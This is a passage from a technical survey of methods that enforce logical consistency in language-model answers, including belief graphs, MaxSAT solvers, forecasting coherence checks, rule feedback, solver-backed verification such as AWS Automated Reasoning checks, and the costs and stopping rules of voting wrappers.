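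BeliefBank also put related earlier answers into the prompt to influence new ones. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but changed its answer when the prompt included "swallows are not fish". Adding earlier answers raised F1 to 79.5% without the solver and 86.6% with it, only 0.8 points above the solver alone. This method can also spread mistakes. When the prompt included an earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

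### Rules written by the model

Most questions don't come with a list of checked rules. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, had GPT-3 produce the related statements itself. The name refers to Socrates' method of questioning people until their contradictions show. To judge a true-or-false statement, the wrapper works as follows:

1. It asks the model for reasons why the statement is true and reasons why it is false. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", one reason for "false" is that Kirk is a character in Star Trek.
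2. It asks the model about each reason and about its negation. A reason passes if the model accepts one and rejects the other.
3. If a reason fails, the wrapper asks for reasons for and against that reason, and drops any branch that never reaches a statement that passes.
4. A MaxSAT solver labels the original statement and the surviving reasons so as to satisfy the greatest total weight of answers and logical links.

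The method scored 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2% on three sets of commonsense questions, compared with 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% for a vote over 20 samples. Jung and colleagues chose the settings using these development questions, but the method scored similarly on separate test questions (75.0%, 68.3% and 85.3%).

Much of the gain came from a small model, trained separately from GPT-3, that judged whether one reason supported or contradicted another. Without it, the first score fell from 72.5% to 65.6%. The comparison with voting also didn't give both methods the same budget. A full tree has 18 reasons, which take 54 queries to write and check, although most of those queries need only a one-word reply. The checks also require token probabilities.

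*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which does this on a larger scale for multiple-choice questions. It turns each option into a statement and prompts an 11-billion-parameter model for reasons, then for reasons behind those reasons, up to five levels deep. It also adds the negation of every statement and a rule that one option should be true. In one example, the model labelled both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true, and gave the spider statement higher confidence. The solver used the model's own answers about mammals and rodents to reject the spider statement.

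A typical graph had about 600 nodes, and each call to extend or score one took about two seconds. Solving the finished graph took less than a millisecond. The table gives percentages before and after the repair.

| Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EntailmentBank, development | 87.5 → 96.1 | 78.6 → 81.8 |
| EntailmentBank, test | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OBQA, test | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
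| QuaRTz, test | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

The 3.2-point accuracy gain in the first row comes from the questions used to tune REFLEX's settings. On test questions from the same source, the gain shrank to 0.5 points. Across all three test sets, the net gain amounted to about five more correct answers out of 1,623, while consistency rose by 8 to 11 points on every set.

The source of the rules probably explains much of the difference from BeliefBank. REFLEX takes both its statements and its rules from the model, so anything the model doesn't know is also missing from the graph. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers, about 30% involved a missing rule, such as the fact that a person with two lungs can survive losing one. About another 30% involved a wrong belief that the solver failed to correct, because the model was too confident in it or the graph held too little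 evidence against it. REFLEX does provide an explanation that matches its final answer, which was one of its main aims.

### Consistency between probabilities

Many questions, especially about the future, call for a probability instead of true or false, and these probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten rules, including these four.

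| Rule | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

If a model assigns a probability of 70% to rain and 60% to strong wind, for example, its probability for both must be between 30% and 60%.

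Forecasts are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests for this using Bruno de Finetti's theorem that forecasts are coherent exactly when nobody who bets at the stated odds can guarantee a profit. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. At those odds, a bettor can sell one ticket on each party for 60 cents apiece. Each ticket pays $1 if its party wins, so the bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

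Paleka and colleagues turned this guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. Their bettor trades with an automated market whose prices move with each trade. If p is the forecast for A and q the forecast for not-A, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a number 0.1 away from 1, but they score 0.057 because the same gap is more serious near certainty. By this standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction websites and 52% of questions based on news articles.

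A wrapper called ArbitrageForecaster uses the same calculation to repair inconsistent forecasts. It writes a logically related question, asks the model both questions, and replaces the forecasts with the prices that would maximise the bettor's guaranteed profit. For a negation pair, the new forecast for A is the average of p and 1 − q on the log-odds scale (the log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p))). Forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for its negation become 0.45 and 0.55.

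One repair doesn't guarantee consistency, since the wrapper repairs each question separately. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the first two forecasts become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure on its own output up to four times. Each repetition doubles the forecasts needed for a pair of questions, so four repetitions require 16 forecasts.

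With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, repeated repairs made forecasts more consistent with the negation and paraphrase rules, which the wrapper enforced. They did not reliably make forecasts more accurate or more consistent with the other rules.

### Why forcing coherence adds so little accuracy

More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, which makes this failure surprising at first. Paleka and colleagues measured how inconsistency correlated with the Brier score (the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome) across a range of models and prompts. The correlation was 0.62 on the prediction-website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For violations of the conditional-probability rule alone, it was 0.92 and 0.71. Violations of the negation rule predicted accuracy much less reliably, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

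A model with more knowledge of the world should do better on both measures, which is enough to correlate them. Adjusting a weaker model's numbers until they agree doesn't add any of that knowledge.

The repair guarantees a better total score for the pair of forecasts, but not a better forecast for the question the user asked. In the example above, the forecast for A falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the forecast for not-A from 0.6 to 0.55. If A happens, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome falls by 0.107 for the first forecast and rises by 0.117 for the second. The total rises by 0.010, which is exactly the bettor's profit. A user who asked only about A gets a worse forecast if A happens and a better one if it doesn't. Whether the repair helps on average depends on whether the model's answer about not-A holds useful information that its direct answer lacks.

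Coherence also constrains forecasts only very weakly. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives a similar case for questions with three possible labels. A system that assigns every label a probability of 1/3, and "not this label" 2/3, satisfies every rule in the paper's test but gives no information about which label is correct.

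*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) argues that when two forecasts are logically inconsistent, a wrapper should go back to the evidence and reasoning behind both and combine them into one view. This could improve accuracy because each line of reasoning may contain facts that the other missed, which are lost if the wrapper only averages the final numbers. In the paper's example, the second of two events can happen only if the first does, but the model rates the second as more likely. The smallest repair sets both probabilities to 0.45, but this implies that the first event can never happen without the second, which the model had no reason to conclude.

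### How coherent current models are

The strongest models now leave little incoherence to repair, at least on short, self-contained problems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models in October 2026 on the law of total probability. In one problem, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The model estimates the chance of closure directly. In separate calls, it estimates the chance that one source, a newspaper, is careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The right answers fit together like this:

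0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figure implied by its other answers by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by only 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, equivalent to about 9 points for a forecast near 50%. Models that wrote more reasoning were not more coherent.

In all seven models, direct answers tended to be less accurate when they were further from the figure built from the parts (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Some of this is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which one is wrong. The built-up figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, and using it instead reduced the average error for only three of the seven models, and only slightly. When the two estimates were far apart,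 the built-up figure was more accurate 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% of the time for Haiku. A repair rule tuned on Gemini would therefore tend to make Haiku's answers less accurate.

How researchers obtain the probabilities also affects their coherence. In September 2026, Li and colleagues asked models about 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. For Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning off, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when read from the model's first token and 0.122 when the model wrote the probabilities out. With first-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs, whereas with written ones it more often accepted both. For JEV, the decision model from the section on selection, the difference was only 0.064. JEV was less coherent with three options, where its probabilities for mutually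 exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* also finds that forecasts are less coherent when the logical relations between them are richer, even from models that do well on simple cases. In its tests, which used stock market data, models differed more in coherence than in accuracy. As in the earlier work, more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

### Telling the model which rules it broke

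A solver or an averaging formula changes the answers without querying the model again. CONSISTRE, Sun's relation-extraction system, instead gives the model a list of the rules its answers broke and the facts that are missing. This feedback is much more specific than the general criticism in Self-Refine. The first main test used 998 documents from the DocRED collection and ten rules, such as the rule that a father's relation to a child implies the reverse relation.

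Feedback raised GPT-5.2's consistency score from 0.10 to 1.00, while F1 fell from 0.298 to 0.294. In the first-pass baseline, the model's answers triggered 347 rule instances and satisfied only 33. With feedback, they triggered 1,300 and satisfied them all. Stating the rules in the prompt, with no feedback or extra calls, raised consistency to 0.59 and F1 to 0.304.

Consistency can rise without accuracy partly because a rule can be applied to false facts as well as true ones. If the model wrongly lists a as the spouse of b, adding b as the spouse of a repairs the violation and creates a second error.

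The other reason is that DocRED's annotators missed many true relations, so its answer key is incomplete. A later revision, Re-DocRED, increased the number of listed facts for these documents from 12,275 to 34,631. Sun scored the same GPT-5.2 outputs against both versions. Reflexion, in the table, is another general revision method.

| Method | F1, original key | F1, revised key |
| --- | --- | --- |
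| One call | 0.298 | 0.286 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.304 | 0.288 |
| Feedback on broken rules | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Reflexion | 0.327 | 0.277 |
| Self-Refine | 0.329 | 0.272 |

Under the revised key, Self-Refine fell from first to last of these five, and rule feedback rose from last to first. Self-Refine's revisions had deleted 6,942 facts. Only 14% of those were true by the original key, so most of the deletions looked right, but 31% were true by the revised key. Of the facts that rule feedback called for adding, 14% were true by the original key and 43% by the revised one.

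Re-DocRED's editors could have caused this reversal by using similar rules to fill the gaps, but Sun's ten rules account for only 6.8% of the facts they added. The reversal is therefore good evidence that an incomplete answer key can make the wrong method look best. It is weaker evidence that the feedback itself helps, because the feedback's lead of 0.010 over a single call was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

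On DWIE, where the answer key contains nearly every fact that the dataset's rules imply, the program that adds all implied facts beat the feedback loop at less than a third of the cost, as reported in the first section. The program improved on a single call's score of 0.671 by about 0.04. The loop in that comparison also asked for written reasoning. Without the reasoning, the loop scored 0.644, lower than the single call, partly because asking the model to check its consistency made its first draft worse. The program beat the best loop in all three runs, but this difference also missed the corrected significance threshold.

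The rules came from DWIE's creators, so the program had some of the same advantage as BeliefBank's solver. The facts it added were almost exactly as likely to be right as those GPT-5.2 had listed, so the gain in F1 came from finding more of the true facts.

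## Why a consistent answer can still be wrong

Enforcing logical rules has raised consistency much more reliably than accuracy. Someone who trusts an answer because a wrapper made it obey the rules is relying on five premises:

1. The rule is true in the domain.
2. The questions are worded or translated so that the rule applies to them.
3. An error on one question contradicts the answer to another.
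4. When answers conflict, the repair keeps the true one.
5. The wrapper's guarantee covers what the user relies on.

If any of these fails, the final answers can obey the rule and still be wrong.

### A rule with missing exceptions

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives an example from an airline's refund policy. The policy begins with a statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, and later lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. When a language model translated the policy into logic, it turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions.

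If a chatbot says that a passenger who was denied boarding can get a refund, it is right under the policy, but its answer breaks that rule. The translation also included a rule granting refunds for denied boarding, so the solver reported a conflict between the two rules. Without the second rule, the solver would have rejected the correct answer and approved one that wrongly denied the refund.

Models also use rules that aren't in the problem. In a logic puzzle from Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), Bob is smart and smart people are green. The correct answer to whether Bob is white is Unknown, because no rule in the puzzle stops a person from being both colours. Claude Sonnet 4 treated green and white as mutually exclusive and answered False. A wrapper that takes its rules from the model, as REFLEX does, could enforce this false rule on all the other answers.

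### Negation in English

In logic, "All of the guests may leave" becomes ∀x (Guest(x) → MayLeave(x)), and a program negates it by putting ¬ in front. The result can only mean that at least one guest does not have permission to leave.

Adding "not" to the English sentence gives "all of the guests may not leave", which has at least three readings. The correct negation is that some guest lacks permission to leave, but the sentence can also mean that no guest has permission or that the guests might stay.

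Suppose the premises say that Ann is a guest and may leave, but don't say whether other guests may. The model correctly answers Unknown for the original statement. If it reads the negated sentence as "no guest may leave", it also correctly answers False, because Ann may. CGD-PD, the wrapper that checks a statement against its negation, would then apply its negation rule to the one definite answer, False, and wrongly return True for the original statement.

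### Errors that match

A contradiction reveals an error only if the model gets one of the two questions right. If Claude made the same assumption about colours when judging "Bob is not white", it would answer True. This is consistent with answering False to "Bob is white", so both answers would pass the check, although both should be Unknown.

A check that compares the answers to a pair of yes-or-no questions misses an error when the model gets both wrong. Let e be the error rate on each question and m the rate at which the model gets both wrong. The check then misses a share m/e of the wrong answers to the original question. If e is 20% and the errors are independent, m is 4% and the check misses a fifth of those wrong answers. If both wrong answers come from the same mistaken belief, m is also 20% and the check misses them all.

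A model can therefore become more coherent and trigger fewer warnings without becoming more accurate. This matters more for current models because Potash found that the strongest ones were already nearly coherent on short problems.

### Repairs that only satisfy the check

The negation rule can't determine which of two conflicting answers to keep. That choice must depend on other evidence, such as the model's confidence or another call to the model, and this evidence can favour the wrong answer.

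Some wrappers have the model revise its answer until a check passes. An and colleagues tested this with several checkers on questions about policy documents, allowing up to ten revisions. Human annotators had marked 14 of the questions as unanswerable from the documents, so any checker that approved an answer to one of them made an error.

| Checker | Approved before revision | Approved after revision | Unanswerable questions approved |
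| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver with three translations | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three model judgements combined | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| One model judgement | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |

When a single model judgement was enough to approve an answer, revision produced an approved answer to almost every question, including all 14 that had no answer. Fourteen questions is a small sample, but the results clearly show that combining a lenient check with many attempts mostly selects answers that pass the check, whether or not they are correct.

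### What CGD-PD guarantees

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), another version of the CGD-PD paper, describes the wrapper's "hard guarantee" that the label it returns for a statement H always belongs to a consistent pair of labels for H and not-H.

The negation rule gives each of the three labels a matching label for not-H, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any wrong answer. A program that answered True to everything would have the same guarantee, and so does the single call that served as the baseline. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "Consistency is not the same as truth" and that correctness still depends on the model's judgements.

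CGD-PD doesn't provide the stronger guarantee that separate runs of the wrapper on H and on not-H give matching labels. A run on not-H also has to classify the double negation "NOT: NOT: H", a prompt that the run on H never uses. The model's replies can also change between runs. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke found small differences in accuracy across three runs for several models, even with the temperature set to 0.

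A developer could remove both problems by simplifying the double negation to H and reusing saved replies. Most paths through the algorithm would then give matching labels, because accepting a consistent pair, applying the negation rule and asking the two yes-or-no questions all treat H and not-H symmetrically. The adjudicating call could still produce a contradiction, because each run sends its own adjudication prompt and the model could return True for H in one run and True for not-H in the other.

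Running the wrapper once on a claim and flipping the label for its negation would guarantee consistent answers but would not make any answer more accurate. Counting how often separate runs on the claim and its negation contradict each other would be more informative, because each contradiction would reveal an error.

### What a solver proves

Some wrappers use the model only to translate a problem into formulas and leave the logic to a solver. A sound solver removes errors of deduction, but it proves only that a conclusion follows from the formulas it received, and a translation error can give those formulas a different meaning from the original problem. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) similarly warned that showing a translated knowledge base to be free of contradictions doesn't show that the translation is faithful.

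Suppose a problem requires a total above 100 and the model writes "total < 100". Both constraints have solutions, so the solver returns "satisfiable" for both. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, studied such errors in 950 translations by language models. In 260 of the translations, the solver gave the same verdict as it did for a reference translation, although the formulas were not equivalent.

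Methods for detecting such errors can be scored by how often they rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is always. The solver's verdict scored 0.5 by construction, and agreement among five translations scored 0.863. On a smaller set, translating the formulas back into English and comparing the result with the original scored only 0.578.

A verifier that Singh and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.961 on the 950 translations, but only 0.830 on altered formulas from FOLIO. In a full question-answering system, voting over five attempts and the trained verifier together raised accuracy from 65.5% to 76.8%. Voting accounted for 9.3 of the 11.3 points, and the verifier for about two.

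Valid syntax is also weak evidence of a faithful translation. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) forced models to write only grammatical formulas, which requires control over how the model generates text. With this constraint and no examples in the prompt, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model produced formulas that ran on 60% of FOLIO problems, up from 7%. But its final answer was right on only 21% of all problems, or 35% of those where the formulas ran, which is about what guessing among three labels would achieve.

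### How much solvers add

On ProofWriter, a benchmark of short rule-based puzzles, three early solver systems using GPT-4 or GPT-4o gained 12 to 26 points over written reasoning, though they also used refinement or voting. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke compared one attempt at written reasoning with one translation passed to a solver. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's reasoning model and GPT-5, the solver changed average accuracy across three standard benchmarks by −0.25 to +0.63 points. These models already scored at least 96% without it.

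The solver helped more on generated puzzles that needed longer chains of deduction.

| Deduction steps needed | Written reasoning | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

Accuracy with the solver fell from 96.0% to 73.7% as problems got longer, because the model had more chances to mistranslate a rule or use two names for the same property. The solver's logic doesn't get worse with length. Some models can reason well but translate badly. GPT-5-nano, for example, scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with written reasoning and 45.0% with the solver, probably in part because the study replaced any translation that didn't run with a random guess.

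A solver can also check the reasoning one step at a time. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each step along with the premises and background assumptions it uses. A translator turns these into formulas, and the solver tests whether the step's conclusion follows. If the step scores too low, the model receives feedback and tries again from that point.

The LogicTrack experiments covered seven models on eight benchmarks. The share of steps that the solver could not verify fell in 52 of the 56 combinations, but accuracy also fell in 17 of those 52. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 56. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 79.9% on ProofWriter. On LogiQA, a set of exam questions, its share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 54.5%. Many of the other changes were small. A step can be valid and still rest on a bad assumption.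 LogicTrack uses a model to judge whether each assumption is acceptable, but that judgement can also be wrong.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a solver-backed check for chatbots that answer questions about policies. First, a language model translates a policy document into rules and variables, which the customer can review and correct. Then, for each chatbot answer, several models translate the question and answer into the same variables. By default, a solver tests the answer's claim against the rules only if all the translations agree.

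The table lists the possible results. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, also measured how often answers with each result became Valid within five rounds of revision.

| Result | Meaning | Became Valid after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules | Not applicable |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | The claim fits the rules but doesn't follow from them | 68.8% |
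| No translations | The policy has no variables for some of the text | 40.0% |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree too much | 24.6% |
| Impossible | The stated facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict each other | 0% |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | Not reported |

A check can return Valid even when the policy leaves out a relevant fact. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check might find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

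An and colleagues report that the checks exceed 99% "soundness", which they define as 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions. They tested 563 answers three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed. The system made 179 approvals in 1,689 decisions, and 10 of those were wrong:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

By this measure, a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The system approved only 14.9% of the right answers, and 5.6% of the answers it approved were wrong. Its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), but in this test only soundness reached that level.

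The plain model judge also came closer to Amazon's system than the headline figures suggest. The judge approved an answer only when three judgements agreed. It made 396 approvals, of which 30 (7.6%) were wrong, and its soundness was 98.2%. With so few errors, that 7.6% is not clearly different from the 5.6% for Amazon's system. If the judge had made only 179 approvals with the same error rate, its soundness would have been 99.2%. Most of the difference in soundness therefore came from Amazon's system approving fewer answers.

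Human review of the rules seems to help. After reviewers spent several hours on the airline's refund policy, the checker approved 45.5% of right answers, up from 25.0%, and the number of its approvals that were wrong fell from 2 of 13 to 0 of 20. But the reviewers had already run some of the test cases while correcting the rules, and 20 approvals is a small sample. A checker that is wrong in 14% of its approvals would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 20.

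### Alarms that need no answer key

Consistency checks can still detect errors without an answer key. If a rule is true and applies to two questions, a violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. Violations also put a lower limit on the error rate. If the answers contradict each other in 30 of 200 pairs, at least 30 of the 400 answers are wrong, or 7.5%. The true rate could be much higher, and even a model with no violations could get every answer wrong.

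An alarm can also expose a bad rule, as in the refund case. An and colleagues found that Impossible results consistently pointed to subtle inconsistencies in the translated rules, which are hard to spot by reading a long policy.

They defend the low approval rate in a similar way. An unapproved answer can go back to the model or to a person, so rejecting a right answer causes a delay rather than a wrong decision. This is reasonable when a wrong approval would do serious harm. But 89% of the decisions in their test were not approvals, so the benefit depends heavily on what happens to those answers next.

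### Safeguards

A wrapper that can't resolve a contradiction should report it and abstain. CGD-PD returns Unknown when the model answers yes to both of its yes-or-no questions and also when it answers no to both, so some contradictions can't be identified from its output. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses separate prompts to ask whether an answer can be verified and whether it can be refuted. A wrapper that saves both replies can distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

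The right next step for a flagged answer depends on why it was flagged. The revision results above suggest returning Invalid and Satisfiable answers to the model, with a limit on the number of rounds and a different verifier for the final version. If the wording is ambiguous, it is better to ask the user to clarify, and Impossible results should go to whoever maintains the rules. Amazon's checks report findings but never block an answer, so the customer's own software has to do this routing.

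*SymDiag* (2026) translates each reasoning step in two independent ways and compares the results to distinguish translation faults from reasoning faults. If a failure disappears after a minor rewrite, such as renaming a variable, it classifies the failure as a translation fault.

Someone also has to check that the rules match what the organisation intends, which is hard to do by reading formal code. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable terms which requests a computer access policy allows. In the paper's user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

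For every override, the wrapper should log the original answer, the related answers, the rule, the step that made the change and the final answer. Huang and colleagues note that their published results lack this detail, so readers can't tell which step caused each change. With such a log, people can label a random sample of overrides and count how many wrong answers each step corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

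They should also label a sample of unflagged answers as right or wrong, because when the compared answers all make the same error, none is flagged. If all 100 answers in such a sample are right, the error rate among unflagged answers is probably below 3%.

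## What the extra calls cost and when to stop

A wrapper's bill is the sum of what its calls cost:

cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

If n calls are alike, they cost n times as much as one. Most of that cost is usually output, because providers charge more per output token than per input token and count hidden reasoning as output. OpenAI says one reply can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It also warns that a reply can reach its token limit before any visible text appears, in which case the user still pays for the tokens used.

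### The price of one more right answer

The useful figure for a buyer is the cost per additional right answer:

(wrapper's cost − baseline's cost) / (right answers gained).

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a user has 1,000 math problems, each with a 200-token prompt and a 5,000-token reply. Each call costs $0.0008 for input and $0.10 for output, so one call per problem costs $100.80 in total. Eight votes per problem bring the total to $806.40, which is $705.60 more.

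On MATH-500, eight votes raised the accuracy of Althoubi's four reasoning models by an average of 1.1 points. If Opus gained the same, the user would get 11 more right answers per 1,000 questions, at about $64 each. The baseline's right answers cost about 11 cents each if it was right 95% of the time. The $64 cost would rise to $353 if the true gain were 0.2 points and fall to $35 if it were 2 points.

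Two discounts can lower these costs a lot. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, which return results later, so the $64 would fall to $32. Prompt caching stores a prompt so that later calls can reuse it at a lower price. This helps with votes over a long document because every call sends the same text. With a 50,000-token document and 1,000-token answers, one Opus 5.5 call costs $0.22 and eight cost $1.76. If the first call stores the document and the other seven reuse it, the eight calls cost $0.48 in total.

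The table shows the number of extra calls per unit of accuracy gain, calculated from results in earlier sections. The rows come from different models and tests, so they show the range of this ratio but don't rank the methods.

| Wrapper and test | Calls per question | Can calls run in parallel? | Gain over one call, in points | Extra calls per right answer gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
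| Vote, PaLM on GSM8K | 40 | Yes | 17.9 | 218 |
| Vote, four reasoning models on MATH-500 | 8 | Yes | 1.1 | 636 |
| Self-verification, Gemini 1.5 Pro on MATH | Roughly 10,000 | Within each stage | 8.2 | About 120,000 |
| Revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 on SAT | 2 | No | 18.0 | 6 |
| Revision, GPT-4 on GSM8K | 5 | No | −6.5 | None gained |
| Debate, copies of open models on GSM8K | 9 | Within each round | 3.3 | 242 |
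| CGD-PD, GPT-5.2 on FOLIO | 4.36 on average | In pairs | 4.4 | 76 |
| P(Yes) search, Qwen3.8-27B on puzzles | 217 scored answers | Partly | 21.9 | About 990 |
| REFLEX, multiple-choice test questions | Hundreds | Within each level | 0.3 | Tens of thousands |

Calls also differ in how much text they generate. A P(Yes) evaluation generates almost none, while a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens for one vote. For long loops, dollars are a better unit than calls. Poetiq's loop on ARC-AGI-2 cost about $30 more per task than Gemini 3 Pro alone and gained 23 points, or about $131 per additional task solved. The cheapest gain was on DWIE, where a program added the facts that the rules implied, with no extra calls.

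### Waiting time

Calls that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. If each call needs the previous reply, the user waits for all of them in turn. Sixteen parallel votes cost as much as sixteen successive revisions of the same length, but they can take about as long as one call. CGD-PD falls in between, because a developer could run its six calls as three successive pairs.

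The more replies a wrapper requests, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If 5% of replies take more than a minute, at least one of 16 will do so 56% of the time. A vote doesn't always have to wait for the slowest reply, though, because once nine of the 16 agree, the other seven can't change the result.

Paying more can shorten the delay. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. At top speed, three successive calls in that mode would take about 1.2 times as long as one ordinary call and cost six times as much.

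### Stopping when the vote looks settled

Voting over a fixed number of replies wastes calls on questions where the first few replies already agree. In *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks the votes after every reply and stops when the leading answer is likely enough to stay ahead however many more replies are sampled.

The usual version uses only v₁ and v₂, the vote counts of the most frequent answer and the runner-up. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) gives the calculation. Let θ be the first answer's long-run share of the votes that go to either of the two. If every value of θ is equally plausible before the first vote, then θ has a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution after the votes are counted. The wrapper stops once the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a chosen threshold.

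When all v votes agree, that probability is 1 − (1/2)^(v + 1). Three matching votes give 93.75% and four give 96.9%, so with a 95% threshold the wrapper stops after four. The leader needs six votes if the runner-up has one, eight if the runner-up has two, and nine if the runner-up has three.

The threshold does not limit the error rate for each question, because the wrapper checks after every vote and so has many chances to stop on a chance run of votes for the wrong answer. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%. The less likely one wins the first four votes in 4.1% of runs and reaches a 6–1 lead in a further 1.8%. The wrapper therefore stops on it in 5.9% of runs by that point, and later checks add to this figure.

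Other rules use different evidence. *ConSol* (2025) applies a sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the votes so far and repeats the comparison after each vote. In the paper's simulations, this test matched Adaptive-Consistency's performance with fewer samples on average. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes several others, including Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which stops when the last few replies all agree, regardless of earlier ones. BlendASC shares one budget across a set of questions and gives more samples to the uncertain ones. ReASC also uses token probabilities, so it can't run on interfaces that don't provide them.

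*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* alternates between written solutions and programs, and can stop when the two kinds agree. It also runs the Beta test, because some problems suit only one of the two. Ma and Zhang's results with executed programs suggest that agreement between different methods is probably better evidence than agreement between repeats of one method.

### The Bayes-factor rule

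The Beta calculation ignores answers that haven't appeared yet. Komiyama and colleagues allow for them by adding a small weight, 0.3 in their experiments, for everything unseen. After each reply, their wrapper does the following:

1. It counts the votes for each of the s different answers seen so far.
2. It draws 1,000 random sets of answer probabilities that are plausible given those counts and the weight for unseen answers.
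3. It takes P, the share of these sets in which the current leader has the highest probability.
4. It calculates the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the votes fit the claim that the leader is the model's most frequent answer than the claim that it isn't. This is approximately s × P / (1 − P).
5. It stops if the factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of replies reaches a maximum, and returns the leader.

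With two answers seen and P at 95%, for example, the factor is 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38.

On MATH-500 with GPT-OSS-20B, the wrapper matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples with an average of three, and of a fixed 100 with about ten. It reduced tokens by less than it reduced samples, because it stops early mostly on easy problems, whose solutions are already short. Komiyama and colleagues put the overall reduction in computation at two to five times. They drew the samples from stored replies and excluded those with no readable answer, but a real user would have paid for those replies too.

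Checking after every reply is also slower than making calls in parallel. A compromise is to request replies in groups of, say, four and check after each group, which wastes at most three calls per question.

### CITE's guarantee

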